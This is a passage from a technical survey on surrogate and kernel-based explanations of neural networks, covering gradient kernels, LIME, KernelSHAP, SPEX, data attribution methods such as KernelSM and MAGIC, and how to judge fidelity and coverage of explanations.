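Engel and colleagues also used each kernel to detect the altered test images, flagging an image if at least three of its five most similar training images had the square. With the trNTK, they caught every altered image and almost never flagged an ordinary one. The unnormalised version worked almost as well, even though its surrogate had a τ of only 0.13 on the same images. A kernel can therefore be used to find the training examples behind a shortcut even if its surrogate doesn't reproduce the network's confidence.

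This evidence comes from images. To run a text version, researchers could add a rare word and a false label to a tenth of the training reviews, then compare the two models on new reviews that contain the word. Gradient kernels might do better than the final embedding, because a language model has separate parameters for each token. Reviews that share a rare word would have overlapping gradients in parameters that other reviews hardly affect. Malladi and colleagues did not test this, since none of their tasks included a planted shortcut.

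### Copying the network or learning the task

A surrogate fitted to the true labels, as Engel and colleagues' were, may agree with a network because both learned the task from the same examples. The planted shortcut does not rule this out. The surrogate was also trained on the false labels, so it could have learned to associate the square with the planted label without relying on the network.

A control could use a kernel from a differently trained network. Suppose an auditor has networks A and B, fits one surrogate with each network's kernel on the same labels, and compares both surrogates with network A. These τ values are hypothetical:

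| | Surrogate with A's kernel | Surrogate with B's kernel |
|---|---|---|
| The kernel captures something specific to A | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| The agreement mostly reflects the shared task | 0.80 | 0.78 |

In the bottom row, the two kernels predict A almost equally well, so the high τ is no reason to think the attributions explain A in particular. The auditor should also compare A with B directly, because if the two networks behave almost identically, even surrogates that copy their own networks well should get similar scores.

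The choice of B determines what the control can detect. Using a network with the same design and data but a different random start separates what one training run learned from what most runs would learn. Using an untrained network shows how much of the result comes from the design and the labels alone. For the yellow square, B could be a network trained on clean images. If a surrogate with B's kernel and the false labels also followed the square, we could learn little about A from the result for its kernel.

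Engel and colleagues' four BERT-base models, each with a different random seed, could supply four matched and 12 mismatched pairs of network and surrogate for such a control, without further training of the networks. If the matched pairs did not score clearly higher than the mismatched ones, the τ of about 0.8 for the trNTK would be evidence that the surrogate had learned to judge grammar, but not that it had copied a particular model.

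### When the developer chooses the surrogate

A developer under audit may have an incentive to try all the available kernels and measures and report only the most favourable result. On BERT-base, for example, the final embedding has the best score for shared mistakes but nearly the worst τ. For the network with the planted shortcut, a report limited to ordinary images would have left out the 81-point failure.

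The attributions leave even more room for choice, because the sentence weights are not unique in a surrogate that uses plain dot products of final embeddings. For BERT-base and Engel and colleagues' training set, there are at least 8,747 independent ways to change the weights for each class without changing any output. A developer could often shift credit from an embarrassing training sentence to harmless ones without affecting any measure of fidelity.

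Researchers have demonstrated this kind of manipulation with other surrogates. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, searched for short lists of rules that closely matched an unfair model's decisions, and found some that looked considerably fairer than the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, manipulated the model instead of the surrogate. Their classifiers discriminated on real data but behaved harmlessly on the altered copies that LIME and SHAP use, so the explanations pointed to harmless features. The second approach would not carry over directly to a gradient kernel, which doesn't use altered copies.

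One proposed safeguard is to check whether a surrogate's fidelity, or how well it matches the model, differs between groups of people. In *Washing the Unwashable*, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) found significantly larger differences for surrogates designed to hide unfairness than for those that were not. The check works because a surrogate that looks fairer than the model has to disagree with it somewhere, and the disagreements tend to fall in particular groups. The check would not detect a developer who changed only the attributions and left every output alone.

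To prevent that, the auditor could fix the kernel, the fitting procedure and the fidelity measures before seeing any results, then fit the surrogate independently. This requires access to the network's parameters and training data, or a trusted third party who has it. The auditor should also choose test texts that the developer has not seen, including unusual ones. If several sets of attributions fit equally well, the auditor can check whether a sentence stays important in all of them. If its contribution changes sign between sets, the auditor can determine the sentence's effect only through a further experiment, such as retraining the network without it.

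## Surrogates fitted by removing words, prompt examples or training tasks

Removing a word, a prompt example or a training task and observing how the output changes gives direct evidence of whether it mattered. But there are too many combinations to test them all. A text of 100 words has 2¹⁰⁰ versions with some words missing, and 50 training tasks allow about 10¹⁵ different training sets. Researchers therefore test a sample of the combinations and fit a surrogate that predicts the results for the rest.

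A string of 0s and 1s, called a mask, records which parts are present. For each mask in the sample, researchers run the network on the altered text or prompt, or retrain it on the altered data. They then fit a simple function from masks to outputs. If the function is linear, it has the form

g(s) = β₀ + β₁s₁ + … + β_d s_d

and βᵢ is the attribution of part i. LIME and KernelSHAP fit this function to words. Ilyas and colleagues fitted it to training examples in 2022 and called the result a datamodel.

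### LIME and KernelSHAP on one sentence

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", where the praise depends on two words that sound negative on their own. Suppose a network gives favourable sentences a positive score, and an auditor wants attributions for "never", "fails" and "impress". The scores below are invented, and the other three words always stay in place.

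| Text | Network's score | LIME weight (σ = 1) | KernelSHAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her acting never fails to impress | 3 | 1.00 | Must match exactly |
| Her acting … fails to impress | −2 | 0.37 | 1/3 |
| Her acting never … to impress | −1 | 0.37 | 1/3 |
| Her acting never fails to … | 1 | 0.37 | 1/3 |
| Her acting … … to impress | 2 | 0.14 | 1/3 |
| Her acting … fails to … | −2 | 0.14 | 1/3 |
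| Her acting never … to … | −1 | 0.14 | 1/3 |
| Her acting … … to … | 0 | 0.05 | Must match exactly |

LIME's weighting kernel is an exponential that falls with distance from the original text, as *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) describes. The table uses

exp(−D²/σ²)

where σ is the kernel width and D is the straight-line distance between the two masks, so D² is simply the number of missing words. For text, LIME normally uses cosine distance, which gives different values but also grows as more words go missing.

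KernelSHAP's weighting kernel depends on how many of the d words are present. With m words present, it is

(d − 1) / [C(d, m) × m × (d − m)]

where C(d, m) is the number of ways to choose m words from d. With three words, every incomplete copy has the same weight. With all six words of the sentence, copies that keep one or five words would have a weight of 1/6, and copies that keep three would have only 1/36. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) derived this kernel so that the fitted coefficients would equal the Shapley values, whereas earlier weighting kernels had been chosen by rule of thumb.

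The formula gives infinite weight to the full text and the empty one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains that, in practice, the surrogate has to reproduce the model's scores for both texts exactly. The attributions therefore add up to the difference between the two scores, which is 3 in this example.

### The effect of kernel width

Fitting a linear surrogate to the eight scores gives these attributions:

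| Method | "never" | "fails" | "impress" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, σ = 0.5 | 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| LIME, all copies weighted equally | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The network is the same in every row, but the surrogate gives "fails" twice the importance of "impress" with a narrow kernel and no importance with equal weights.

This happens because each coefficient averages the effects of adding a word to different copies. Adding "fails" raises the score by 4 when both other words are present, but lowers it by 4 when only "impress" is present. A narrow kernel gives almost all the weight to the first case, whereas with equal weights the effects cancel.

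Both answers are valid. The narrow kernel measures the effect of small changes to the full sentence, while equal weights give a word's average effect across all the fragments. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) likewise reports that using KernelSHAP's kernel instead of LIME's significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among the features. An auditor who receives LIME attributions without the kernel width cannot tell which effect they measure.

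The choice of which model output to fit also matters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that LIME fits an unbounded linear function to probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1. Fitting it to raw scores avoids this mismatch, but the attributions then describe changes in score rather than probability. For example, raising a score from 0 to 1 moves the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, while raising it from 3 to 4 only moves it from 0.95 to 0.98.

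### Errors from sampling and unnatural text

An auditor can test all eight copies of a three-word text, but for a longer text the attributions depend on which copies are sampled. Suppose the auditor in the example had tested only four copies and weighted them equally. The attribution for "never" would be 5 if those were the original and the three copies with one word missing, but −1 if they were the original, the empty copy and the copies that keep only "never" or only "fails".

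Larger samples reduce this problem but do not remove it. For example, a linear surrogate for a 300-word review might account for half of the variation in the network's score, with every word contributing equally. If the score has a standard deviation of 1, each word's coefficient is about 0.08 in size. With 1,000 copies that each omit a random half of the words, the standard error of each coefficient is about 0.05. The surrogate would therefore rank these equally important words in a different order each time the auditor repeated the fit.

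*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) proposes fitting many surrogates to resampled data and checking how closely they agree on the ranking. This reveals instability from sampling, but not errors that all the surrogates share, such as those caused by strange inputs.

Removing "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, but removing "fails" leaves "Her acting never to impress", which is as unnatural as the fragments in the deletion tests. Kang and colleagues replace missing words with a mask token, a placeholder used in pretraining models such as BERT. They also test Llama models, which are trained to predict the next word, normally without this placeholder.

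*Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that KernelSHAP's correctness depends on how one computes the output for an incomplete input. If a different placeholder lowered the score of "Her acting … fails to impress" from −2 to −3 and left the other scores unchanged, the attribution of "never" would rise from 1.3 to 1.7. Removing whole sentences from a long document is safer, because the remaining text is still grammatical.

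### Adding interactions between words

Fidelity for these surrogates is usually an R² over masks. In the example, the best linear fit to all eight copies has an R² of only 0.17. Predicting the scores from KernelSHAP's attributions gives an even lower R² of −0.61, because its surrogate matches the scores of the full and empty texts and so fits the other six less well.

The missing piece is the interaction between "never" and "fails". Adding a single term for this pair raises R² from 0.17 to 0.92. Kang and colleagues write such surrogates as a Fourier expansion, a sum of terms that each cover a set of words. Let n, f and i stand for "never", "fails" and "impress", with a value of +1 if the word is present and −1 if it is missing. The eight scores are then exactly

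0.5n + 0.5i + 1.5nf + 0.5nfi

The largest term is positive when "never" and "fails" are both present or both missing, and negative when only one is there.

A text of 100 words has about 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, so a direct search soon requires too much computation. SPEX relies on most terms being close to zero. It chooses masks using an error-correcting code, which can recover a message from a noisy signal, and uses the network's outputs to identify the few large terms. This takes about 20,000 runs of the network for 100 words.

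Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs roughly tenfold in *ProxySPEX*. They found that removing one word or image patch from an important combination left a smaller important combination more than 80% of the time. Boosted decision trees are good at finding such nested patterns, so *ProxySPEX* first fits trees to the network's outputs and then extracts the interactions from the trees.

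The two studies tested DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on film reviews, and Llama models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on questions about longer texts. In a comparison that also included an image-captioning model, ProxySPEX reproduced the outputs about 15% to 25% better on average than linear surrogates did. ProxySPEX kept improving as the number of masks grew, even after linear surrogates had stopped. Butler and colleagues also cite a negative R² for SHAP on such data, as in the example. SHAP values are meant to divide up a prediction, and they can do so correctly but still be a poor surrogate.

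These figures mostly measure fidelity far from the original text, because the R² weights every possible mask equally and a random mask removes about half of the words. For a 300-word review, nearly all the test copies lack between 130 and 170 words. A surrogate could predict these fragments well and still be wrong about the effect of removing one sentence. An auditor who cares about small changes should also test copies with only a few words missing. The method also needs many runs, between 5,000 and 20,000 for a review of this length by Butler and colleagues' formula.

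Interactions between words can suggest causes of an error that single words do not. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, and asked whether it is true that one should not pull the lever. The model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a harmful interaction among both occurrences of "trolley", "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues take as a sign that the model may be over-fitted to the original puzzle. This hypothesis is reasonable but rests on one case. Telling the same story with a tram and a switch could test it.

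These surrogates need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they also work on closed models. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies one to GPT-4o mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. But this surrogate has 181 million parameters, more than BERT-base, so a person can read its attributions but not the surrogate itself.

### Prompt examples and training tasks

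Zhang and colleagues' kernel surrogate, KernelSM, takes masks over prompt examples or training tasks as input. It uses kernel ridge regression with the RBF kernel, the kernel for strings of 0s and 1s introduced earlier.

A linear surrogate is often enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that its coefficients are close to influence functions when items barely interact. In a test with logistic regression on medical data, they retrained the model 455 times, leaving out a different training example each time. The measured effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the linear surrogate's coefficients and 0.97 with influence functions.

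A linear surrogate may not be as accurate for a neural network. When Zhang and colleagues trained a small transformer on an arithmetic task with ordinary gradient descent, the surrogate's accuracy collapsed as training continued. Its accuracy did not collapse when they used training methods that limit the curvature of the loss.

The simplest pattern that a linear surrogate cannot fit is exclusive-or, where either of two tasks helps on its own but the two cancel out together. For example, two tasks might teach a model incompatible answer formats. Performance is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The kernel surrogate uses Zhang and colleagues' default settings, λ = 0.1 and γ equal to 1 divided by the number of tasks. Fitted to all four combinations of the two tasks, the surrogates make the following predictions.

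| Tasks in training | Actual performance | Linear surrogate | Kernel surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 |
| A only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| B only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| A and B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The linear surrogate gives both tasks a coefficient of zero, as if neither had any effect. The kernel surrogate recovers the pattern, although the ridge penalty pulls its predictions towards the middle.

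It can do so only because its data include the case with both tasks. Without that row, the kernel surrogate would predict 1.01 for A and B together, because the most similar cases in its data are the two successes. The linear surrogate would predict 2. A kernel surrogate can represent an interaction, but it must learn it from subsets that contain the interacting items together.

### Estimates in place of retraining

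For training tasks, Zhang and colleagues replace retraining with the first-order expansion and logistic regression described earlier, so linearisation introduces errors before they fit the kernel machine. They compute the starting model's outputs and gradients only once, however many subsets they test.

Measuring the effect of prompt examples requires no training, but running a large model on hundreds of prompts is still slow. Here the expansion starts from one anchor prompt and estimates the output for another prompt from the difference between their embeddings, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to those embeddings.

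The average error of these expansions was between 0.4% and 1.0% of the output in three settings and 2.4% on modular arithmetic, although the figure in the paper's summary is less than 2%. The masks also ignore the order of the prompt examples. Zhang and colleagues found that reordering the examples changed the loss by about 11% of its mean, which they consider minor for classification. They expect order to matter more for prompts that demonstrate step-by-step reasoning.

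### The linear datamodeling score

To check such predictions, researchers compare them with what really happens. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute the LDS in four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data.
2. Retrain the model on each subset and record its output on a test item.
3. Predict the same outputs with the attribution method.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation, which compares the rankings of the actual and predicted outputs.

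For prompt examples, researchers run the model with each subset instead of retraining it. If four subsets have actual losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 and predicted losses of 0.3, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, only the first two are in the wrong order, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) is 0.8. A perfect ranking scores 1 and an unrelated one scores about 0. Despite its name, the LDS can also evaluate non-linear surrogates.

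Retraining limits the size of the models researchers can test. *GRASP* (2026), which concerns pretraining data, computes the LDS with a 50-million-parameter language model.

Zhang and colleagues compared linear and kernel surrogates in five tests. Two used Qwen3-8B with prompts of four examples drawn from 50 candidates. In one, SST-2, the model judges the sentiment of film reviews. In the other, a coin-flip task, it reads which people flip a coin and decides whether the coin is still heads up. Two more used a two-layer transformer that learned arithmetic modulo 97, with the training equations divided into 25 groups. The last used a robot-arm control system trained on subsets of ten tasks.

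| Test | Linear surrogate's LDS | Kernel surrogate's LDS |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Coin flip | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Modular addition | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Modular quadratic | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Robot tasks | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The kernel surrogate scored highest every time, but its scores on the language tasks are far from 1. If the outputs are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.54 means the kernel surrogate puts two random prompts in the right order about 69% of the time, compared with 65% for the linear surrogate. On SST-2, the figures are 63% and 61%. Guessing would give 50% in both cases. With 500 candidate examples instead of 50, the kernel surrogate scored 0.53 on coin flip and 0.31 on SST-2.

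The arithmetic results are also uncertain. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 subsets and used 40 to fit the surrogate, which left ten for testing. Two unrelated rankings of ten items have a correlation beyond ±0.3 about 40% of the time. Averaging over five runs reduces this noise, but the score of 0.30 on addition still has a standard deviation of 0.12.

### How much of the gain comes from interactions

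Unlike the linear surrogate, the kernel surrogate can represent interactions and has a ridge penalty that restrains the fit. The penalty alone could help a good deal when there are 50 coefficients to estimate from 80 prompts.

Zhang and colleagues' results help separate the two. Besides the RBF kernel, they tested a degree-1 polynomial kernel, which can express only additive effects. The table gives the surrogates' residual errors (lower is better). CIFAR-10 refers to an image classifier trained on subsets of 50 groups of pictures.

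| Test | Linear surrogate | Additive kernel | RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Modular arithmetic | 4.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Prompt examples | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the improvement required a non-linear kernel. The additive kernel produced about three quarters of the improvement on modular arithmetic and about half on prompt examples. The linear surrogate is therefore a weak baseline on the last two tests, and a better-fitted linear model would probably achieve part of the same improvement.

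A second set of results supports this for prompts. Zhang and colleagues varied γ, which controls how quickly similarity fades, on an in-context task whose default LDS of 0.54 matches that of the coin-flip task. At a γ of 0.00001, the kernel is nearly flat and its predictions are almost exactly additive, yet the LDS was still 0.51, well above the linear surrogate's 0.43 and within the noise of 0.54. The residual error rose from 0.65 to 1.02, but the LDS did not reflect this because it uses only the ranking.

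The surrogate also had too little data to learn most of the interactions between particular prompt examples. Fifty candidates form 1,225 pairs, and a prompt of four contains six of them. If the 80 prompts used for fitting are random, about two thirds of the pairs never appear in any prompt, so the surrogate has no direct evidence about how the examples in those pairs interact.

The kernel surrogate's higher LDS is not proof that prompt examples interact strongly, though this doesn't make it worse than the linear surrogate. A fairer comparison would give the linear surrogate the same ridge penalty, then measure how much the LDS rises when the surrogate can also model interactions.

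### Much higher scores from a linear method

The best current scores come from MAGIC, a linear method by Ilyas and Engstrom. It gives every training example a weight, which is 1 in the ordinary training run and 0 if the example is removed. It then works backwards through every step of the ordinary run to calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would change the output on one test item. It predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their individual effects.

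With 1% of the training data removed, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 on an image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA. The best earlier method scored about 0.25 on the image classifier, and earlier methods did no better than guessing on Gemma-2B. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reports an LDS of 0.995 for MAGIC when fine-tuning a 92-million-parameter language model, with predictions checked against 300 retrained models.

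These scores are not directly comparable with KernelSM's. Removing a random 1% of the data is a small change, and the effects of small changes tend to be additive. MAGIC's accuracy falls as the change grows. On Chen and colleagues' image classifier, its LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. KernelSM deals with larger changes, such as leaving out three of ten tasks or swapping all four examples in a prompt, where a linear approximation around the full training set is less likely to work.

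MAGIC also makes a narrower prediction than other methods. It holds the starting parameters and the order of the data fixed, and predicts how one particular model would have turned out with different data. Other methods predict the average outcome over new training runs, where random variation limits how accurate even a perfect method can be. An auditor investigating a particular model usually needs the narrower prediction.

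This method requires a training run that can be reproduced and is smooth, meaning that small changes in the weights have predictable effects. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need adjusting first. Each test item also takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. For one CIFAR-10 image, that was 15 minutes on one GPU.

Chen and colleagues reduced the computation by measuring combinations of test items together. For 500 test items, their method had an LDS of 0.55 on the language model with 100 backward passes instead of 500, and 0.39 with 50 passes. The near-perfect scores therefore still require a separate calculation for every output the auditor wants to explain.

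### What a single score per item hides

A kernel surrogate does not have a separate coefficient for each prompt example or task. To score an item, Zhang and colleagues draw many subsets, use the surrogate to predict the model's performance with each, and average the predictions for the subsets that include the item. This average leaves out the interactions that the kernel was chosen to represent.

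In the exclusive-or example, the subsets that include A are "A only" and "A and B", with predictions of 0.79 and 0.18. Their average is 0.48, the same as B's. A third task with no effect would also have this average. Someone choosing two tasks by these scores would have no reason to avoid A and B together, even though the surrogate predicts that this combination will fail.

The averages can still be useful when interactions are weak. Zhang and colleagues used them to choose the four highest-scoring prompt examples for Qwen3-8B. On SST-2, the loss was 0.16 with these examples and 0.20 with examples chosen by the linear surrogate. On coin flip, the losses were 0.02 and 0.05, respectively. The standard deviations were at least as large as these differences, so the advantage is uncertain.

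On the coin flip task, the highest-scoring examples resembled the question. If the first person in the question flipped the coin and the second did not, the same was true in the top example. The top example also had the same answer as the question, so the three cases that Zhang and colleagues show are not enough to tell whether Qwen3-8B benefited from the matching pattern or merely copied the answer.

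An auditor can keep the interactions by computing the surrogate's predictions for combinations of items. For two items, the interaction is the prediction with both, minus the predictions with each one alone, plus the prediction with neither. In the exclusive-or example, this gives −1.2, where the true value is −2, and the negative sign indicates that the tasks interfere with each other. To choose a prompt, one could also use the surrogate to score all 230,300 possible sets of four examples from 50. Each set requires only 80 kernel values, so an ordinary computer can score them all in a few seconds. The best few sets could then be run on the real model to check the predictions.

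## Short readable explanations against complete ones

A kernel machine's score is a sum over all its weighted examples, often thousands, and few people will read more than about five. The KDA templates show one landmark or a handful out of 500. A short explanation works well if the examples it shows account for most of the score. Otherwise, the reader may mistake part of the calculation for all of it.

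### How much of the score the reader sees

Coverage is the share of the score that comes from the examples shown:

coverage = (sum of the attributions shown) / (sum of all attributions)

Suppose 8,000 training questions each contribute 0.001 to a Location score and five more each contribute 0.02, for a total of 8 + 0.1 = 8.1. An explanation that shows the top five has a coverage of 0.1/8.1, or about 1.2%. Those five are the most influential questions, each contributing 20 times as much as any of the others, but deleting all five terms would only lower the score to 8.0. To reach 50% coverage, the explanation would have to list 3,955 questions.

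This definition can give a coverage above 100% when large positive and negative attributions cancel. If the supporting examples add up to 10 and the opposing ones to −9, the score is 1. Five examples that contribute 0.4 each total 2, so their coverage is 200%. Dividing by the sum of the attributions' absolute values instead gives a more sensible 2/19, or about 11%.

Cancellation on this scale occurs in practice. The extended version of *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) compares several attribution methods on an image classifier trained on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. The negative attributions added up to 53.7% of the positive ones for one method and 98.7% for another. For the second method, subtracting the negative attributions leaves only 1.3% of the positive total, so a list of supporting examples alone would be a very incomplete explanation.

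### Whether a few examples dominate

Engel and colleagues never saw a few training examples dominate their surrogates' attributions, and the examples with the highest attributions carried little weight compared with the bulk of the training data. They conclude that showing only the top examples, without the full distribution, may be misleading, and they call the usual assumption that a few examples explain a decision "misguided".

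Part of their evidence is a plot of the attributions for a picture of a dog. The average attribution always fell within the middle half of the values. A few enormous values would have pulled it outside that range, so this rules out extreme concentration, but a few attributions could still make up much of the score. Suppose 8,000 attributions are evenly spaced between 0 and 0.002, and five more are 0.6 each. The average is 0.0014, which is within the middle half (0.0005 to 0.0015), yet the five make up 27% of the score. Reporting coverage directly would show how much the largest attributions contribute for each text.

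Engel and colleagues think cosine normalisation, which divides each kernel value by the lengths of the two gradients, causes the spread in attributions. Without it, the middle half of the attributions lay much closer together. Removing it also reduced Kendall's τ, from 0.81 to about 0.5 on BERT-base and from 0.78 to 0.66 on ResNet18.

This comparison doesn't establish a trade-off between short explanations and faithful ones. Removing normalisation changes which texts count as similar, so the two surrogates use different kernels and neither is a shortened version of the other. The normalised final-embedding kernel also had a low τ on BERT-base, and removing normalisation from the trNTK did not lower the rate of shared mistakes on that model. A proper test would keep one kernel, restrict the surrogate to fewer and fewer examples, and record τ and coverage each time.

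Low coverage can also result from how the weights were chosen. When a surrogate uses plain dot products of BERT-base's final embeddings, the weights are not unique. A set of 768 suitably chosen training sentences, one for each number in the embedding, can reproduce the last layer exactly, so all the other sentences could have zero weight. The same decision can therefore look spread widely across the training sentences or fairly concentrated, although 768 is still far too many to read.

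### Surrogates with fewer examples

Some fitting procedures set many weights to exactly zero. *Kernel Methods for Surrogate Modeling* (2019) explains this for support vector machines, which are named after their support vectors, the training examples with non-zero weights.

Yolcu and colleagues use this property to shorten explanations of neural networks. Their method, called DualDA in the extended version, keeps the network's earlier layers and replaces the last one with a support vector machine, which is trained to score the correct class of each example at least 1 higher than any other class. Training examples where the lead is more than 1 get a weight of zero. Representer points, by contrast, almost never give an example a weight of exactly zero.

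The setting C determines how heavily the fit penalises examples that miss the margin, and in this method a higher C leaves fewer support vectors. At C = 0.1, the top 0.1% of the AwA2 training pictures accounted for all of the attribution. AwA2 has about 37,000 pictures, so this means at most 37 supporting pictures and a similar number of opposing ones. Deleting any picture with zero weight and refitting the support vector machine would change nothing if the embeddings stayed the same, but retraining the whole network without that picture would change the embeddings.

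Yolcu and colleagues also measured the fidelity of explanations of different lengths. They compared the surrogate with the original network on the direction of the last layer's weights, the direction of the output scores, and the predicted labels. Agreement was high overall, and most of the measures peaked at C = 0.001, which gave explanations of intermediate length. Within the range they tested, shortening an explanation did not always lower its fidelity. However, none of the three measures corrects for the agreement expected of any two accurate classifiers.

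Shortening an explanation after fitting worked much worse. Yolcu and colleagues kept only the largest weights of the representer-point surrogate, matching the number of support vectors that DualDA used. Fidelity was already low on AwA2 after the mildest cut, but fell less on CIFAR-10. Training a support vector machine sets most weights to zero and fits the others to work without them, whereas a later cut discards whatever the removed examples contributed. The KDA's cut-off also comes after fitting, but it shortens only the explanation and does not change the network's decision.

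The right length for an explanation depends on what the auditor needs it for. DualDA was better at detecting shortcuts when it kept more support vectors, probably because these included more of the pictures containing the shortcut. It was better at choosing a small training set when it kept fewer. Support vectors are the examples that are hardest for the surrogate to classify, since easy ones lie outside the margin. An auditor may therefore see borderline or mislabelled examples even when a typical example would make a clearer analogy.

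These results all come from images, and the number of support vectors is not always small. In the question-classification experiments with tree kernels, the support vector machine used 71% of the training questions as support vectors.

### Training the network to have a short explanation

Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to be Explained with Fewer Examples*, train the network and its surrogate together. Training minimises

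network's error on the labels + λ × (mismatch between surrogate and network) + η × (number of examples in use)

Ordinary training requires a quantity that changes smoothly, but a count of examples changes only in whole numbers. Iwata and Yoshikawa therefore multiply each example's weight by a gate between 0 and 1, add random noise to the gates during training, and penalise the probability that each gate is open.

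They compared joint training with two alternatives. Fitting a surrogate to a finished network preserved the network's accuracy, but the surrogate matched the network's labels poorly when restricted to a few examples. Using the surrogate as the classifier made fidelity perfect by definition but reduced accuracy. Joint training achieved high fidelity with few examples and roughly the same accuracy as the ordinary network. The tests used small networks on three tables of measurements and 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, so they provide little evidence about language models.

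An auditor examining a finished network cannot use joint training, because it produces a different network. But Iwata and Yoshikawa also suggest a check that works for any surrogate. For each new text, the system can compare the surrogate's label with the network's, without knowing the correct answer. If a five-example surrogate predicts Number and the network predicts Location, the system can warn the reader or withhold the explanation.

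Engel and colleagues suggest an alternative surrogate that predicts by a vote among the nearest neighbours. With five neighbours, the explanation would always show everything the surrogate used. They did not test how closely such a surrogate would match a network.

### Prototypes and group totals

A prototype stands for many similar examples. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) builds prototypes into a text generator called PRISM. PRISM replaces a transformer's usual output layer with a set of learned prototype vectors, only a few of which are active for each predicted token. Each active prototype adds its own contribution to the scores of the possible next tokens, so a short list of prototypes can account for the whole prediction.

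Such a list is complete only in terms of prototypes. Each prototype is a vector, and a reader has to infer its meaning from training tokens with similar embeddings. Training makes this easier by encouraging each prototype to lie close to some real tokens. But if 10,000 tokens lie close to a prototype and the reader sees five, those five may not show everything the prototype represents, which is the same coverage problem again. PRISM is also a method for building a new model, so it cannot explain an existing one.

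Adding up attributions by group needs no new model. Suppose the Location score of 8.1 came from these 8,000 training questions instead:

| Group of training questions | Number of questions | Total contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 300 | +4.2 |
| Other places | 2,200 | +5.1 |
| Numbers | 2,500 | −0.8 |
| Everything else | 3,000 | −0.4 |

Four lines cover the entire score, including the evidence against it, and one question from each group can illustrate it. They also show that, on average, a question about a capital counts about six times as much as one about another place. Engel and colleagues similarly plot averages by class.

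The choice of groups affects what the explanation reveals. If 40 mislabelled questions drove the decision, the total for a group of 2,200 could hide them. Grouping by class is quick but hides differences within a class, while clusters found by a computer may be hard to describe. Showing the largest individual attributions alongside the group totals would guard against both problems and give the top examples the context that Engel and colleagues ask for.

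### Trees instead of long lists of words

Explanations that score words have the same difficulty, because a 300-word review has 300 LIME coefficients. Their sum can also be misleading. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) describes a photograph that a network labelled as an Eskimo dog with 83% probability. LIME gave the two most important parts of the picture weights of 0.4 and 0.3. With only the first part visible, the probability was 77%, and revealing the second raised it by just 4 points.

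LIMEtree fits a regression tree to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input. A regression tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a word is present, and predicts the average output of the copies that gave the same answers. One tree can predict the probabilities of several classes at once, so its explanations of different classes are consistent with each other. Sokol and Flach show that the tree can match the network perfectly under certain conditions. They tested the method on images.

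The sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" shows how fidelity depends on the tree's depth, the number of questions it asks before making a prediction. These are the best trees of each depth for the eight invented scores used earlier:

| Depth | Final groups | R² over the eight copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.00 |

The linear surrogate had an R² of 0.17. The tree of depth 2 does much better because it splits on "never" and then on "fails", which captures their interaction. For the full sentence, it predicts a score of 2, while the network's score is 3. The reader follows only one path, in which both words are present and the score is therefore positive.

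The tree of depth 3 is perfect because it is a lookup table, with a separate group for every copy. With 20 words, such a tree would need about a million groups. A single path would still have only 20 steps, but nobody could check the whole tree. Limiting the depth is a more visible compromise than cutting off a list of weights, because the auditor can measure the fidelity of exactly the tree that the reader sees.

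### Whether the similarity has a readable reason

Even one training sentence may be a poor explanation if the reader cannot tell why it counts as similar. With a simple tree kernel, it is possible to list the shared fragments and their weights. For "dogs bark" and "dogs sleep", the kernel value of 0.96 breaks down as follows:

| Shared fragment | Weight |
|---|---|
| "dogs" below its noun node | 0.40 |
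| The rule S → N V | 0.40 |
| The two joined together | 0.16 |

The first two fragments account for 83% of the similarity. Longer sentences share too many fragments to list, so Pighin and Moschitti developed a way to search trained support vector machines for the fragments with the largest weights.

Fragments can also shorten the explanation of a whole decision. If φⱼ(x) is the amount of fragment j in text x, the kernel machine's score, leaving out the constant, is

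Σᵢ αᵢ Σⱼ φⱼ(xᵢ)φⱼ(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ(x) [Σᵢ αᵢφⱼ(xᵢ)]

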